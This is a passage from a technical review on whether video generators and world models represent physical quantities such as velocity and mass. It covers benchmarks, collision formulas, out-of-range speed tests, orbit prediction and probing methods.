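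| MAGI-1 | three seconds | 55.2 | 60.3 | 54.7 | 54.4 |

Only V-JEPA 2 helped every generator by more than a point or two. When MAGI-1 started from a single frame, the gain came mostly from better timing. Its overlap ignoring time barely changed, from 0.252 to 0.253, while its frame-by-frame overlap rose from 0.146 to 0.239, which accounts for about 5.8 of the 6.8 points gained. V-JEPA 2's surprise therefore contains information about how events unfold over time in footage of real scenes as well as simulated ones.

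But a video can have low surprise for reasons other than correct physics, such as leaving out the event that the prompt asked for. In a test with text prompts alone, selection raised the share of MAGI-1's videos that an automatic judge rated physically consistent from 25.0 to 32.8 per cent, but the share that matched the prompt fell from 54.4 to 45.3 per cent. People who compared the videos preferred the physics of MAGI-1's selected and guided videos and did not notice a loss in how well they matched the prompt.

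*PhysForce* (2026), which uses V-JEPA's error as a reward, guards against such shortcuts by measuring the error only where the scene should be changing and by filtering out videos that are static, too active or visually degraded. Both precautions improved agreement with the true physics.

The gain on Physics-IQ also doesn't show that V-JEPA 2 represents velocity or mass. Rejecting videos in which an object melts, vanishes or starts moving at an odd moment may be enough to choose well among 16. Yuan and colleagues report that V-JEPA 2 is limited on weight and friction. A more specific test would have it choose among videos of one event that differ only in an object's speed after an impact.

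### The same event in another colour

Physics-IQ doesn't test whether changing a ball's colour would change how it rolls in a generated video. The motion should stay the same, because it depends on the ball's mass and the forces on it, which colour doesn't affect. In training footage, however, colour is often correlated with the type of object. Orange balls are often basketballs, for example, so a generator that relies on surface statistics might make a ball bounce higher when it is orange.

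*CRONOS* (Begiristain, Dünkel and Kortylewski, 2026) tests this with 2,025 rendered videos of objects that fall off an edge, collide, or pass behind something. It changes the colouring, the camera's viewpoint, the object or the surrounding scene, one at a time. Changing the colouring or the viewpoint leaves the physical motion the same, but changing the object can alter its mass and friction, so the motion may have to change.

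The beginning of a video rarely determines the outcome, so each version has three correct continuations. For collisions, these differ in the moving object's mass. The benchmark compares a generated video's motion with all three and uses the best match. It also scores the stability of the background, the object's appearance and its shape, and a language model judges whether the event is plausible. A video succeeds only if it passes every measure. The best generator, MiniMax-H3, succeeded in 36 per cent of cases.

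To measure the effect of a change such as a new colour, Begiristain and colleagues calculate

sensitivity = (average difference in quality between colours) / (average difference in quality between random seeds).

Suppose a generator's videos of a red, a blue and a green ball score 0.60, 0.70 and 0.50. The three differences are 0.10, 0.10 and 0.20, an average of 0.13. If a new random seed typically changes the score by 0.20, the sensitivity to colour is 0.67. These are the sensitivities for collisions when the generator starts from one frame, along with the success rate in per cent:

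| Generator | Colouring | Viewpoint | Object | Scene | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-H3 | 0.57 | 1.52 | 1.04 | 1.48 | 28 |
| Cosmos3-Super | 0.67 | 1.13 | 1.18 | 1.19 | 16 |
| Wan2.2-14B | 0.69 | 1.14 | 1.19 | 1.25 | 17 |
| HunyuanVideo-1.5 | 0.82 | 1.17 | 1.25 | 1.26 | 2 |
| Cosmos2.5-14B | 0.89 | 1.42 | 1.45 | 1.55 | 10 |
| Cosmos2.5-2B | 0.93 | 1.53 | 1.48 | 1.57 | 17 |
| MAGI-1 | 1.16 | 1.71 | 1.48 | 1.81 | 2 |
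| CogVideoX1.5-5B | 1.25 | 1.53 | 1.52 | 1.59 | 1 |

Every generator is least sensitive to colouring, but even for MiniMax-H3 a new colour changes the quality more than half as much as a typical new seed does. MiniMax-H3 is much more sensitive to viewpoint than to colouring. Starting from five frames helps, because they show how fast the object is moving and that the camera is still. For Cosmos2.5-2B, this lowered sensitivity to viewpoint from 1.53 to 1.12 and raised the success rate in collisions from 17 to 31 per cent. The larger Cosmos2.5 model did worse than the smaller one in both settings.

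Begiristain and colleagues conclude that many of the models rely on superficial visual correlations. This may well be true, but sensitivity measures changes in the quality score, not in the motion. If a red ball wrongly stops halfway and a blue one wrongly turns back, both videos may score 0.5, and the generator would look perfectly consistent.

High sensitivity is also ambiguous. The typical difference between seeds is an average over all the generators, so a generator whose videos vary a lot from seed to seed will seem sensitive to everything. Comparing the same colours over many seeds would separate colour from instability, since blue balls would do worse than red ones nearly every time if colour were the cause, but only some of the time if the generator were unstable. Some of the variation between viewpoints may come from the scoring, because a rolling object's outline and texture change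 more from some angles than from others. Scoring the reference videos from each angle would show how much of it does.

The researchers also filmed similar events with real objects. MiniMax-H3's success rate fell from 36 per cent on rendered scenes to 16 per cent on real ones, and Cosmos3-Super's fell from 19 to 9 per cent. The researchers still describe the gap between rendered and real scenes as small. Each generator produced only about 45 videos in this test, so the sizes of these drops are uncertain.

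### Two balls at the moment of contact

Until two balls touch, a model can predict each one by repeating its last movement. At contact both velocities change at once, by amounts that depend on both masses. Suppose ball A rolls at speed u into ball B, which is at rest, and the collision is head-on and loses no energy. Afterwards their velocities are

v_A = u·(m_A − m_B)/(m_A + m_B) and v_B = u·2m_A/(m_A + m_B).

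If A arrives at 4 pixels per frame, the outcome depends on the masses like this:

| Masses | A afterwards | B afterwards | Positions 10 frames later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 0 | 4 | A at 0, B at 40 |
| B three times as heavy | −2 | 2 | A at −20, B at 20 |
| A three times as heavy | 2 | 6 | A at 20, B at 60 |

The frames before contact can be identical in all three cases. A generator has to infer the masses from the balls' appearance or from an earlier collision, or else choose one of the possible outcomes.

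Contact is also brief, so it makes up little of the training footage. In the simulated collisions Liu and Chen used, the objects touched for an average of 1.5 frames out of 30. Garrido and colleagues found that V-JEPA did not significantly outperform untrained networks on some properties, including collisions.

Liu and Chen's networks receive positions and velocities instead of video. In the earlier erasure test, they depended on a contact direction, but the object permanence result failed a comparison with a random control. The permanence test also ended before the hidden objects reappeared, so it doesn't show whether the networks could predict where an object would reappear.

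The study also tracked probe scores for motion, contact and permanence over time. In one of the three kinds of network, the contact score rose around a collision while the motion score fell, and the permanence score rose when an object became hidden. The other two kinds showed the same rises in a simpler test. Liu and Chen conclude that the networks emphasise different physical information during different events. However, the three scores are shares that add up to one, so when one rises, the sum of the other two must fall.

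Another probe used what the networks had computed from the first eight frames to identify, without error, whether a sequence contained free motion, a collision or a hidden object. The objects' paths in those frames may already be enough to distinguish these cases, so a probe on the raw positions and velocities might do as well.

In generated videos, a collision can look right without having the right speeds. On CRONOS, Wan2.2's collisions scored 0.94 out of 1 for plausibility, based on a language model's answers to questions such as whether the objects touched and whether the reaction was realistic. But their motion scored only 0.53 on average for similarity to the closest reference, below the 0.57 needed to pass. Neither score shows whether a generator has inferred the mass, because all three outcomes in the table above would look realistic to most viewers and CRONOS accepts a match with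 any of its three masses.

Measuring speeds in the generated video would be a better test. Momentum is the same before and after a head-on collision, even if the balls lose energy, so the speeds imply a ratio of masses:

m_A/m_B = v_B/(u − v_A).

For the second row of the table, this gives 2/(4 + 2) = 1/3, as it should. An experimenter could begin each video with a real collision, which reveals the masses, and have the generator continue the video with a second collision between the same balls. If the generator uses mass, the second collision should imply the same ratio as the first, even if the balls meet at twice the speed or one of them has a different colour.

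## Predictions outside the training range

Like the test with the ball behind the screen, a test at a speed higher than any in training can show whether a model calculates with velocity or matches familiar clips. Suppose every training ball moved at 1 to 4 units per second across a scene 10 units wide, filmed at ten frames per second. In the first three frames of a test video, a ball is at positions 1.0, 1.6 and 2.2, so it is moving at 6 units per second.

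Ten frames later, a model that computes with velocity predicts the ball at 8.2, while one that matches stored cases slows it to about 0.4 per frame and predicts 6.2. A model could also encode the speed correctly and still predict the wrong position. A probe would read a speed of 6 from its features, but the later layers that turn speed into positions have only received values up to 4 in training. If their output levels off above 4, the ball again ends at 6.2.

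Predicting the ball at 8.2 would therefore be strong evidence that the model calculates with velocity. Predicting it at 6.2 would show that something fails outside the training range, but not whether the model doesn't represent velocity or represents it but can't use it there.

### Balls outside the training speeds and sizes

Kang, Yue and colleagues (2025) ran this kind of test in *How Far Is Video Generation from World Model*, using diffusion generators they trained from scratch on simulated videos of plain coloured shapes. The work dates from November 2024 and doesn't cover the large generators that developers now train on internet video.

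The researchers used three kinds of scene. In uniform motion, a ball moves horizontally at constant speed. In collisions, two balls meet head-on and bounce apart without losing energy. In parabolas, a ball starts with a horizontal velocity and falls. All balls have the same density, so a ball's size determines its mass. Training balls had a radius of 0.7 to 1.5 and a speed of 1 to 4. Test balls outside the training ranges had a radius of 0.3 to 0.6 or 1.5 to 2.0, a speed of 0 to 0.8 or 4.5 to 6, or both.

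The generators had 22.5 to 310 million parameters and learned from 30,000, 300,000 or 3 million videos. Each received the first three frames of a 32-frame video, enough to work out the balls' velocities, and produced the rest. A program located the balls in the generated frames and compared their velocities with the true ones.

Inside the training range, the predictions were almost perfect. For uniform motion, the average error was 0.022 for the smallest model with the least data and 0.012 for the largest with the most, compared with 0.010 when the program that locates the balls is run on the true videos. Outside the range, the largest model's error was 0.427, about 36 times its error inside. More data didn't reliably help. The middle-sized model's error was 0.433 with 30,000 videos, 0.328 with 300,000 and 0.358 with 3 million. A model with 456 million parameters did no better. For collisions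 and parabolas, errors were about ten times as high outside the range as inside it.

Compressing and restoring the true uniform-motion videos raised the error only from 0.0099 to 0.0105, so the network that compresses the videos does not cause the errors outside the training range. The generators could have displayed a fast ball correctly if they had predicted one.

It is harder to tell how far the balls drifted toward familiar speeds, because the reported error of 0.427 also covers balls with a familiar speed and an unfamiliar size. If the test speeds were evenly spread, a model that always produced the nearest training speed would have an average error of 0.6 for the slow balls and 1.25 for the fast ones. The reported error could come from complete drift on a set of mostly slow balls, or from partial drift on a more even mix.

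### Gaps in the training speeds

In another experiment, Kang and colleagues trained a generator on balls with speeds of 1 to 1.25 and 3.75 to 4, then tested it on speeds in between. After the first three frames, the balls tended to speed up or slow down toward one of the two training ranges. With a narrower gap between the two training ranges, most predictions were correct. Adding some of the missing speeds to the training data also helped, even though the total number of videos stayed the same.

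The training data for collisions left out a square block of combinations of the two balls' speeds. The generator predicted collisions at the missing combinations almost as well as at the familiar ones, but made large errors for combinations outside the training range.

The hole in the collision data is easier to fill than the gap in uniform motion. Every single speed inside the hole also occurs in training, paired with a different speed for the other ball, so only the combination is new. And for balls of given masses, the velocities after an elastic collision are weighted sums of the velocities before it. If ball B is three times as heavy as ball A, then A's velocity afterwards is

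v_A′ = −0.5·v_A + 1.5·v_B.

When B arrives with a velocity of −2, A leaves at −4 if it arrived at 2, at −4.5 if it arrived at 3, and at −5 if it arrived at 4. The middle result is exactly halfway between the other two, so a model that averages neighbouring cases would get it right without representing momentum. Success inside the hole in the training range is therefore only weak evidence that the generator has learned a law.

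The researchers also trained a generator on speeds of 2.5 to 4 and tested it on balls moving at 1 to 2.5. When all the training balls moved to the right, the slow test balls sped up. When the training data also included mirror images, some of the slow balls turned round after the third frame and rolled left. Kang and colleagues conclude that the generators generalise in a *case-based* way, by imitating the most similar training example instead of applying a rule.

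Strictly matching the ball to the training example with the closest velocity would not produce these reversals. The velocity of a ball moving right at 1 differs by 1.5 from that of the slowest training ball moving right, and by 3.5 from that of the slowest one moving left. Looser matching would sometimes pick an example moving the wrong way, which fits how occasional the reversals were. A generator that kept to the velocity in the first three frames would not have turned the ball round.

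### When colour, size, speed and shape conflict

If a generator imitates similar cases, it matters which similarities count. To find out, Kang and colleagues trained generators on two combinations of a pair of attributes and tested them on the other two. For example, after training on red balls and blue squares, they started a video with a blue ball. The generator can't match both attributes to a familiar case, so one of them may change after the first frames:

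| Attributes in conflict | What the generated video does |
|---|---|
| Colour and shape | Keeps the colour, changes the shape |
| Size and shape | Keeps the size, changes the shape |
| Speed and shape | Keeps the speed, changes the shape |
| Colour and speed | Keeps the colour, changes the speed a lot |
| Colour and size | Keeps the colour, changes the size slightly |
| Size and speed | Mostly keeps both, with a slight preference for size |

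In the first test, the blue ball became a square and the red square became a ball in all 1,400 cases. In the test of colour and speed, the training videos showed fast blue balls and slow red ones. When the first frames showed a slow blue ball, the model predicted that it would move much faster than it had in those frames. A model that relies on surface statistics would be expected to make this kind of error, since colour predicted speed perfectly in the training videos but has no effect on motion.

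Kang and colleagues rank the attributes from most to least strongly preserved as colour, size, speed and shape. They suggest that the order depends on how many pixels a change affects. Turning a disc into a square of the same width fills in only the corners, about a fifth of the square, while changing its colour affects every pixel. They tested this with a ball and a ring, where changing the shape also means filling or emptying the middle. The model no longer always preserved colour over shape, and sometimes turned a red ring into a blue ring. The ranking therefore depends on the shapes used.

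### New combinations of familiar objects

Kang and colleagues' generators did better when the objects were familiar and only their combination was new. They used a simulator in which a red ball and four of eight other kinds of object, such as bars, jars and grey balls, fall and collide. There are 70 ways to choose four from eight, and the researchers kept ten of them for testing. People then judged how many generated videos broke physical laws:

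| Combinations in training | Training videos | Abnormal, familiar combinations (%) | Abnormal, new combinations (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.6 million | 3 | 67 |
| 30 | 3 million | 3 | 18 |
| 60 | 6 million | 2 | 10 |

A smaller generator trained on all 60 combinations produced abnormal videos in 24 per cent of new combinations, so model size mattered too. Kang and colleagues recommend adding more varied combinations rather than more data. Their experiment increased both together, but the extra data alone seems unlikely to explain the improvement, since the generator trained on six combinations already handled those six well. The percentages measure only whether a video looked possible, and some videos that did had a different outcome from the simulation.

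The generators could also combine events. In one experiment, some training videos showed a blue square sliding past a motionless red ball, and others showed the ball bouncing off a wall while the square stayed still. When both objects moved at once, the generator continued the slide and the bounce correctly. When no training video showed the red ball bouncing, the generator sometimes failed, and the ball disappeared after a collision.

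### What the failures leave open

The case-based reading explains the drift and the reversals, but the generators could still represent velocity. Inside the training range, the test balls were new combinations from the same grid of sizes and speeds as the training balls. An error of 0.012 on them still requires the generator to carry precise speed information from the opening frames to the later ones. Generators trained with only a narrow gap also predicted most of the missing speeds correctly, which suggests that their features vary smoothly with speed. These features could keep tracking speed beyond 4 while the layers after them fail.

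The training loss also doesn't penalize a generator for mishandling a speed of 6, because the training videos only contain speeds between 1 and 4. The rules "balls keep their speed" and "balls keep their speed, which is always between 1 and 4" fit those videos equally well. A generator that has learned the second rule will slow a faster ball to a speed within that range.

Another experiment suggests that the errors outside the training range don't come only from difficulty measuring speed from pixels. Kang and colleagues gave the collision generator the balls' initial state as numbers, in addition to the frames, and its errors outside the range became slightly larger. Describing the state in words made them much larger. Neither result is decisive, because the layers that process these extra inputs had never received out-of-range values.

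The same weakness appears in still images. *Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generalize Basic Visual Skills?* (2026) trained image generators to draw objects at a requested size. They drew the correct size for all the training sizes and 96.8 per cent of the sizes in between, but for only 51.5 per cent of those outside the range. They could extrapolate by about 4 pixels above the range and 2 pixels below it. For position, accuracy fell from 49 per cent at 4.6 pixels outside the range to 11 per cent at 5.8 pixels. A diffusion model's failure on a fast ball may therefore reflect a general difficulty with unfamiliar values rather than a specific difficulty with physics.

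### Accidents in large pretrained generators

Large video generators have trained on so much footage that it is hard to find a speed absent from their training data. In *Dreaming in Distribution*, Peddi, Shanmugam and colleagues (2026) used unusual events instead. They collected 1,487 clips of accidents, mostly falls and other mishaps, with some cooking errors. Annotators marked the moment when each accident became unavoidable, such as when a running child begins to stumble. A generator received the video up to that moment and continued it.

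On a subset of 510 clips, people judged whether the generated video showed the same event as the real one. The generators received either a neutral prompt or a warning that something was about to go wrong, with its likely consequence. A language model wrote the warning after processing only the frames before the cut. The figures are percentages of the videos that people could judge:

| Generator | Same event, neutral prompt | Same event, warning | Physically realistic, neutral prompt | Physically realistic, warning |
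|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wan-2.7 | 14.0 | 62.2 | 45.3 | 57.4 |
| Cosmos3-Super | 10.0 | 16.2 | 33.3 | 43.2 |
| PixVerse | 8.3 | 9.3 | 23.2 | 22.9 |
| Wan-VACE | 6.8 | 19.4 | 21.2 | 7.7 |

Without a warning, the generators tended to return to routine activity. In one clip, the person carries on at a table instead of falling backwards. This resembles the drift toward familiar speeds, but it doesn't settle whether Kang and colleagues' result holds for large pretrained generators. Peddi and colleagues use "out-of-distribution" for departures from everyday activity, and they note that the generators' undisclosed training data may include similar accidents. They also didn't vary a physical quantity such as speed beyond a known range.

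The study limits how far the case-based reading extends to these generators. A warning raised Wan-2.7's score from 14.0 to 62.2 per cent, so its usual failure can't come entirely from an inability to generate accidents. It seems to generate the more common continuation unless the text indicates the rarer one. The size of the gain is uncertain, since the 95 per cent interval for the second score runs from 46 to 78, and the warning supplies part of the answer. With the warning, Wan-VACE generated more of the right events but fewer realistic ones.

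Cosmos3-Super's low score may have another cause. It effectively receives only the last five frames before the cut, about a fifth of a second, which may be too short to show that someone is losing their balance.

### Accurate orbits without a law of gravity

A model can also predict motion well but fail when a new task requires the physical law behind that motion. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* tested this with a transformer that receives the coordinates of planets instead of video, so it doesn't have to find objects in pixels. The researchers trained the 109-million-parameter model on the positions of the planets and the sun, recorded at regular intervals, in 10 million simulated solar systems. It predicted positions in new solar systems with an R² above 0.9999.

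They then trained it further to output the gravitational force on each planet, which by Newton's law is

F = G·m₁·m₂/r²,

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the sun and the planet, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. Given 1 per cent of the true forces in our own solar system, the model predicted the others poorly. The researchers repeated the exercise with five large samples of other solar systems and used a program to search for the formula that best described the model's answers. It found a different formula each time, including F ∝ cos(cos(2.19·m₁)), and never Newton's. A comparison model that received the true masses, positions and velocities led to the correct law in every sample.

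The force test may be harder than it looks because the force on a planet depends on the planet's mass, which hardly affects its orbit, for the same reason that heavy and light objects fall together. The planet's pull on the sun would reveal the mass, but Jupiter, for example, moves the sun by only about a third of the width of the bins the researchers divided the coordinates into. Even a model that used Newton's law might therefore be unable to infer the mass. Asking for the planet's acceleration instead of the force would avoid this problem. The model also did poorly on a broader test of 100 small tasks whose answers were simple functions of masses, positions and velocities, often giving similar answers for very different states.

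Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, attribute part of the failure to the input format. The original model treats each coordinate as one of 7,000 separate tokens, so at the start of training, neighbouring positions are as unrelated as distant ones. In the trained model, a linear probe could recover a token's coordinate with an R² of only 0.86. The researchers trained new transformers on continuous coordinates of a single planet and varied how many past positions each could use. These are the approximate R² values of linear probes:

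| Past positions available | Force | Shape of the orbit |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | 0.9 |
| 100 | 0.9 | 0.998 |

One model is called Newtonian because it seems to compute forces. The other is called Keplerian because it seems to fit an ellipse to the past orbit and continue it. The Keplerian model predicted more accurately.

The force result is less surprising than it sounds. For a short time step Δt, the next position is approximately

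next = 2·current − previous + acceleration·Δt².

A model that accurately predicts the next position from two earlier ones has to supply the acceleration term in some form. A linear probe with access to all three positions can then recover the acceleration by subtraction, which amounts to recovering the force because the planet's mass is fixed. The probe's score shows that the network computes the right correction for the orbits it was trained on, but not that its correction would be right much closer to the sun. Liu, Sanborn and colleagues speculate that force-based models will generalise better, but they didn't test this.

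### Designing models to extrapolate

Two projects from 2026 redesigned the model to work outside its training range. *Learning How the World Evolves* builds the equations of motion into the predictor. It updates position, velocity and acceleration in the model's feature space by ordinary arithmetic, and the network supplies only a correction for changes in acceleration. On tasks modelled on those of Kang and colleagues, the gap between errors inside and outside the training range was more than 20 times smaller than for a diffusion generator.

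If a ball is at positions 1.0, 1.6 and 2.2 in successive frames, the equations that the researchers built in give 2.8 for the next frame without any contribution from the network, and they work at any speed. They also need no correction for a thrown ball, because its acceleration is constant. The network still has to learn features that vary in proportion to position, and to supply the sudden changes in a collision, but much of the extrapolation comes from the equations. The result shows that the opening frames contain enough information to predict a fast ball, so the diffusion generators' failure must come from how they use that information.

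*Semigroup-JEPA* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) extends LeWorldModel by giving the predictor the strength of gravity as a number and training it on several steps of its own predictions instead of one. In the simulated scenes with falling squares and triangles, gravity averaged 4 during training, with a standard deviation of 0.5. The test used 25 values from −2, where objects fall upwards, to 10.

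Over 44 predicted frames, the model's errors for squares were up to 48 per cent lower than those of DINO-WM, a world model with a frozen image encoder. For triangles, its errors in position and velocity were lower, but its error in rotation was slightly higher. In a separate test with a ball in flight, its average position error was about 34 per cent lower, and it did best at 22 of 25 gravity values. A robot controller using the model's features caught a ball in 23.3 per cent of attempts, compared with 9.5 per cent for one using DINO-WM's features.

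The researchers checked that the predictor uses the gravity value it is given by supplying wrong values for the same videos. The prediction error was lowest with the true value and generally grew as the supplied value moved away from it.

Gravity is a favourable case for extrapolation. In free flight, it changes an object's vertical velocity by g·Δt per step, so a network that has learned this straight-line relation between 3 and 5 can continue it to 10. The researchers also prove, for a simplified linear model, that the error in one step is at most

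√(1 + (g − μ)²/σ²) × (a constant that depends on the average training errors),

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of gravity in training. At g = 4.5 the first factor is 1.4, but at g = 10 it is 12. A small error inside the range can therefore become a large one outside it, even when the model receives the correct gravity. Further training on a few videos with gravity at 0, 2, 6 and 8 reduced the error at values in between by 13.6 per cent for squares and 20.8 per cent for triangles.

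The paper gives conflicting explanations for the improvement. Its introduction attributes it to the predictor, but a later experiment points to the encoder. The researchers froze two encoders and trained new predictors on each, and the better encoder kept an advantage of about 12 per cent with either type of predictor. Either way, the model never has to infer gravity from the video, so its success doesn't show that a generator could work out an unfamiliar gravity from video alone.

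### Forecasting failures from internal features

A probe or an intervention would be useful to developers if it could predict which models will fail on new data. *The Objective Decides* (2026) tested both on twelve models that predict how simple physical systems evolve. In all twelve, a probe could read a conserved quantity, one that stays constant as the system moves, with an R² of 1.00. But only six of the models worked outside their training conditions. The other six had learned a shortcut that gave the right answer in training. The intervention, which swapped the quantity's internal trace between cases and measured the effect on predictions, separated the two groups almost perfectly.

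In that study, probe scores did not predict how well models would perform outside the training range, but intervention tests of whether a model used a quantity predicted this well. The result is encouraging for interventions, but twelve models of simple systems provide limited evidence about video generators. The intervention test was also unreliable for linear momentum, which is so closely tied to the models' outputs that changing it alters the prediction almost directly. Even a model that passes a good test of use inside the training range may fail outside it. For example, a generator trained on speeds from 1 to 4 might use velocity perfectly at all of them, yet have later layers whose outputs stop increasing when the speed goes above 4.

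A stricter probing test could help find such cases. *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* (2026), a study of robot controllers, calls a quantity *weakly decodable* if a probe can read it from inputs like those in its training, and *strongly decodable* if the same probe still works, without retraining, when the inputs change. Testing whether the fast ball's speed is strongly decodable would mean training a probe on speeds from 1 to 4 and applying it unchanged at 6.

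Some video features seem to pass a mild version of this test. *V-JEPA-LM* (2026) connects V-JEPA to a language model and trains it to compare the speeds of video clips at ratios of 1:1, 2:1 and 3:1. At 4:1, outside the training range, it was right 99.4 per cent of the time. But a larger difference in speed is easier to detect, and the encoder had probably processed similar speeds in its own training. Both this experiment and Mehta and Baviskar's tests with changed cameras and clutter examined a readout rather than the model's own forecast.

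A probe can fail at a speed of 6 even if the model's features encode speed. Suppose one feature equals the square root of the speed. Between 1 and 4, the rule speed = 3 × feature − 2 is never wrong by more than 0.25. At a speed of 6, the feature is 2.45 and the rule gives 5.3. The feature still identifies the speed exactly, but the probe's straight line no longer fits. *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* (2026) shows that a high R² can't distinguish a flat arrangement of features from a curved one, and that random networks with curved arrangements also score highly. The reverse regression, which predicts the features from the quantity, distinguishes the two arrangements and could help identify in advance which probes are likely to fail outside their training range.

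### Probing and extrapolation in the same model

None of these studies measures both what a video generator encodes about a fast ball and how the ball moves in the video it generates. Kang and colleagues measured only the motion, in generators they had trained from scratch. *The Invisible Hand of Physics* decoded velocity from large pretrained generators using the same simulated balls, but didn't test those generators' own predictions at speeds absent from their training data. Together, the results suggest that generators encode velocity but fail to use it, though the two results come from different models.

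The missing experiment would use one generator for both. Researchers would train it on speeds from 1 to 4, fit a probe on the same range, and then start videos with balls at 4.5 to 6. For a ball at 6, the three possibilities from the start of this section lead to different pairs of measurements:

| What the generator does | Speed read by the probe | Speed of the generated ball |
|---|---|---|
| Computes with velocity | 6 | 6 |
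| Matches familiar cases | About 4 | About 4 |
| Encodes velocity but can't use it at 6 | 6 | About 4, or erratic |

The probe should read features from the frames the generator has to produce. The opening frames already show how far the ball moves between frames, so even an untrained network would pass that information on. A second probe, fitted on all speeds up to 6, would help distinguish missing information from a curved arrangement of features. Both probes need checking on an untrained copy of the generator.

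The last row of the table also needs an intervention, because the probe might be reading a trace of speed that the generator never uses. Researchers could take the features of a ball at 6 and shift them until the probe reads 3. If the generated ball then moves steadily at 3, the generator uses that trace, and its failure at 6 comes from the layers that turn speed into motion. If the ball still moves at 4, either the trace has no effect there or the probe has found a direction that the generator doesn't use.
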